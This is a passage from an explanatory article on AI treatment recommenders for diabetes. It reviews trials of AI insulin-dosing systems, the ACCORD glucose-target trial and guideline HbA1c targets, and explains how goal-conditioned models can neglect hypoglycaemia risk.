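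Simulators also usually assume that somebody carries out the recommendation. Singh and colleagues varied how often this happened in their simulated diabetes and blood-pressure clinics. Policies that accounted for how often staff and patients would follow through kept working when that rate changed, but policies that didn't account for it failed. Only a trial can measure the rate in a real clinic.

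### Trials of insulin dosing

Some learned treatment policies have been used to treat patients, mainly to set insulin doses in hospital. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 38,406 insulin records from 3,275 patients. They measured its error in units of insulin (1.30 on the test data), which suggests that it learned to predict the doses doctors gave. They then treated 23 patients with it for about a week. Between the first and last days, average blood glucose fell from about 204 to 142 milligrams per decilitre, and the share of time patients spent with low blood sugar fell from 1.1% to 0.5%.

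RL-DITR combined imitation with reinforcement learning on the simulated patients. Its doses differed by an average of 1.18 units from those an expert panel chose for 40 patients. The average difference was 1.46 units for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a trial with 16 patients, average glucose fell from about 200 to 155, with no severe hypoglycaemia.

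Neither of these trials had a control group, so they can't show how much of the fall in glucose was due to the program. Patients in hospital for poorly controlled diabetes get regular meals and daily attention from doctors, so their glucose would probably have fallen anyway.

A randomised trial of the first system shows how much a control group matters. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients with an HbA1c between 7% and 11% at three Chinese hospitals to doses recommended by the program or chosen by senior diabetes doctors. For five days, a sensor measured the share of time each patient's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

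| Result over five days | Program | Senior doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the target range | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time between 54 and 70 (low) | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Average glucose, mg/dL | 140 | 144 |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | None | None |

The difference in time in range was 2.7 points after adjustment (95% interval −2.7 to 8.0). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call the program non-inferior if the interval stayed above −6, and it did. The patients whom doctors treated without the program also had an average glucose well below the starting levels in the two uncontrolled trials.

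If the program is an imitator, imitation succeeded here, since the program dosed insulin about as well as doctors with more than ten years of experience. Doctors reviewed each recommendation and adopted 752 of 760, so the trial tested the program under supervision. The trial was too short to measure HbA1c or complications, and it excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, covers this system alongside automated pumps and programs that adjust mealtime doses. It warns that "AI-assisted" describes very different methods. A good result for one method is little evidence for another. None of the three studies above compared different requested targets for the same kind of patient. That comparison would require a trial that assigns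 the target at random. Diabetes researchers have run such a trial, but with doctors choosing the drugs instead of a program.

### The ACCORD trial

ACCORD enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Their average age was 62 and their median HbA1c was 8.1%. As *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* describes, doctors gave one group at least two drugs and aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0%. For the other group, they aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% and reduced treatment if HbA1c stayed below 7%.

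Average HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The doctors did well at reaching their targets, with the intensive group a little above its target and the standard group in the middle of its range. The gap of 1.1 percentage points between the groups is more than six times the estimated gap between the lower and higher requests in the HbA1c experiment.

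But more people died in the intensive group, 257 (about 5.0%) compared with 203 (about 4.0%) in the comparison group. The death rate was 22% higher (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%), and the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years. Slightly fewer people in the intensive group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes (352 compared with 371), but this difference could be due to chance. Weight gain of more than 10 kilograms and hypoglycaemia that required help were more common in the intensive group.

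Nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. NEJM Clinician reports that hypoglycaemia accounted for few of them, and that the extra risk was confined to a subgroup of the intensively treated patients, defined by their average HbA1c during treatment. The harm may therefore have come from how doctors pursued the target in certain patients rather than from a low HbA1c itself.

The reanalysis in *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reaches the opposite conclusion about deaths after adjusting for patients who switched treatment. It estimates the effect of intensive treatment when patients keep to it, which requires assumptions that the original comparison does not. The original comparison is more relevant to choosing what to enter in a recommender, because it measured what happens when doctors are told to aim for less than 6.0%, including every change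 of treatment.

HbA1c is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for things patients care about, such as keeping their sight. A surrogate can be reliable over only part of its range. The American Diabetes Association cites trials in which patients with an average HbA1c of about 7% had less damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves than patients at about 8% or 9%. Lowering HbA1c from 7% to 6% is associated with a further reduction in this damage, but a much smaller one in absolute terms.

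Blood sugar targets in intensive care have a similar history. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness* recounts that early trials suggested that tight control helped, but larger ones, including NICE-SUGAR, found harm or no benefit, particularly because of hypoglycaemia. *Beyond blood glucose targets* found more severe hypoglycaemia in French intensive-care units with tighter targets.

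### Which target to enter

Guidelines recommend a wide range of individual targets. *Caring for Australians and New Zealanders with kidney Impairment guidelines commentary* reports the range in KDIGO, an international kidney guideline, and *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* compares the advice for frail patients.

| Patients | Advised HbA1c | Who advises it |
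|---|---|---|
| Many adults who are not pregnant | Below 7% | American Diabetes Association |
| People with diabetes and chronic kidney disease | An individual target from 6.5% to 8% | KDIGO |
| Frail older adults | 7.1% to 8.5% | Diabetes Canada |
| Frail older adults | Below 8% | American Geriatrics Society |
| Frail older adults | 8% to 9% | US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense |

The American Diabetes Association accepts an HbA1c value below 7% if the patient can reach it without frequent or severe hypoglycaemia or other side effects. It also advises doctors to reduce treatment when its harms or burdens may outweigh its benefits. For patients near the end of life, the comparison of guidelines recommends against routine HbA1c tests, so there is no target value to enter.

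Experts still disagree about the general goal for glycated haemoglobin. *Appropriate glycated haemoglobin testing frequency to monitor patients with type 2 diabetes* argues that 7% to 8% is reasonable for most people, judged on the average of several tests. It reports that aiming below 7% instead of below 8% does not reduce early deaths or cardiovascular events but does increase the risk of hypoglycaemia. It also says the benefits for small blood vessels appear mainly in other surrogate measures, such as protein in the urine, and less in vision loss or dialysis. The American Diabetes Association puts more weight on those benefits and points out that newer drugs can lower blood sugar without causing hypoglycaemia.

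The newer drugs also show that how a patient reaches a target matters. In large trials of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, patients had fewer major cardiovascular events although their average HbA1c was around 7.5%. A model given only the target would rate one of these drugs and insulin equally if both brought the same share of patients below 7%.

None of this guidance supports the normal request in the HbA1c experiment. The requested range, 4.0% to 5.6%, describes people without diabetes and lies entirely below ACCORD's intensive target. Extending the American Diabetes Association's conversion down to 4% gives an average glucose of about 68 milligrams per decilitre, below the hypoglycaemia threshold of 70. The model's weak response to this request is therefore reassuring.

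### Harms that the target leaves out

Doctors consider hypoglycaemia, cost and the burden of injections when they prescribe, often without recording these reasons. A clone keeps some of this caution because it prescribes a drug as seldom as the doctors did, but it can't always identify the patients they were protecting. A goal-conditioned model starts from the same prescribing patterns but changes them according to the target alone.

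Suppose severe hypoglycaemia follows A in 1% of cases in the invented clinic, B in 2% and C (insulin) in 12%. The doctors' prescriptions, or a clone's, would cause it in 2.4% of patients. Goal conditioning on an HbA1c below 7% would raise that to 3.9%, and giving everyone insulin would raise it to 12%. This risk may be why the doctors gave insulin to only 10% of patients.

Adding safety to the target, as a defender of goal conditioning might suggest, barely reduces severe hypoglycaemia in this example. Suppose the target is an HbA1c below 7% without severe hypoglycaemia, and the two outcomes are unrelated within each drug. The model's shares become 27% for A, 53% for B and 20% for C, and severe hypoglycaemia falls from 3.9% to 3.7%. Most patients avoid it on any of the drugs, so avoiding it is weak evidence of which drug they took. The survival target in sepsis had little effect for the same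 reason.

An explicit limit works better for rare harms. If severe hypoglycaemia may occur in at most 3% of patients, the policy with the highest success rate gives B to 90% of patients and C to 10%. It brings 41% of patients below an HbA1c of 7%, more than goal conditioning does, and causes less harm. Guidelines already contain such limits. For people who wear a glucose sensor, the American Diabetes Association recommends spending less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or less than 1% for older adults, and changing treatment if they exceed the limit.

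Over a long course of treatment, a limit on average harm may not be enough. The average is the same whether every patient has one episode of hypoglycaemia a year or one patient in ten has ten episodes and the rest have none. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, therefore limit the probability that a patient's total harm exceeds a set amount, and choose the strategy with the best outcome among those that meet the limit. They prove that this probability can't be calculated one step at a time, so their method must score whole strategies from a fixed list. In five test settings, it kept within limits that a rule based on single estimates exceeded, but its outcomes were somewhat worse. A user can relax the limit and see how much the outcome improves.

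All of these remedies need more data. *Feasibility of glycated haemoglobin target-setting in adults with diabetes* reports that about 70% of people with type 2 diabetes in England and Wales meet their recommended HbA1c target. If 70% also met each of two further targets, and meeting one were independent of meeting the others, only 34% would meet all three, and the model would have about half as many successful examples to learn from. If only 10% of similar patients reached the first target, adding the same two targets would leave about 5% who met all three.

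Rare harms take even more patients to detect. If one drug causes severe hypoglycaemia in 2% of patients and another in 3%, even a randomised trial would need about 3,800 patients on each drug for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When records are used instead of a trial, reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. With an effective sample of 11, as in the four-visit example, there is roughly an 80% chance of seeing no cases of a harm that affects one patient in 50.
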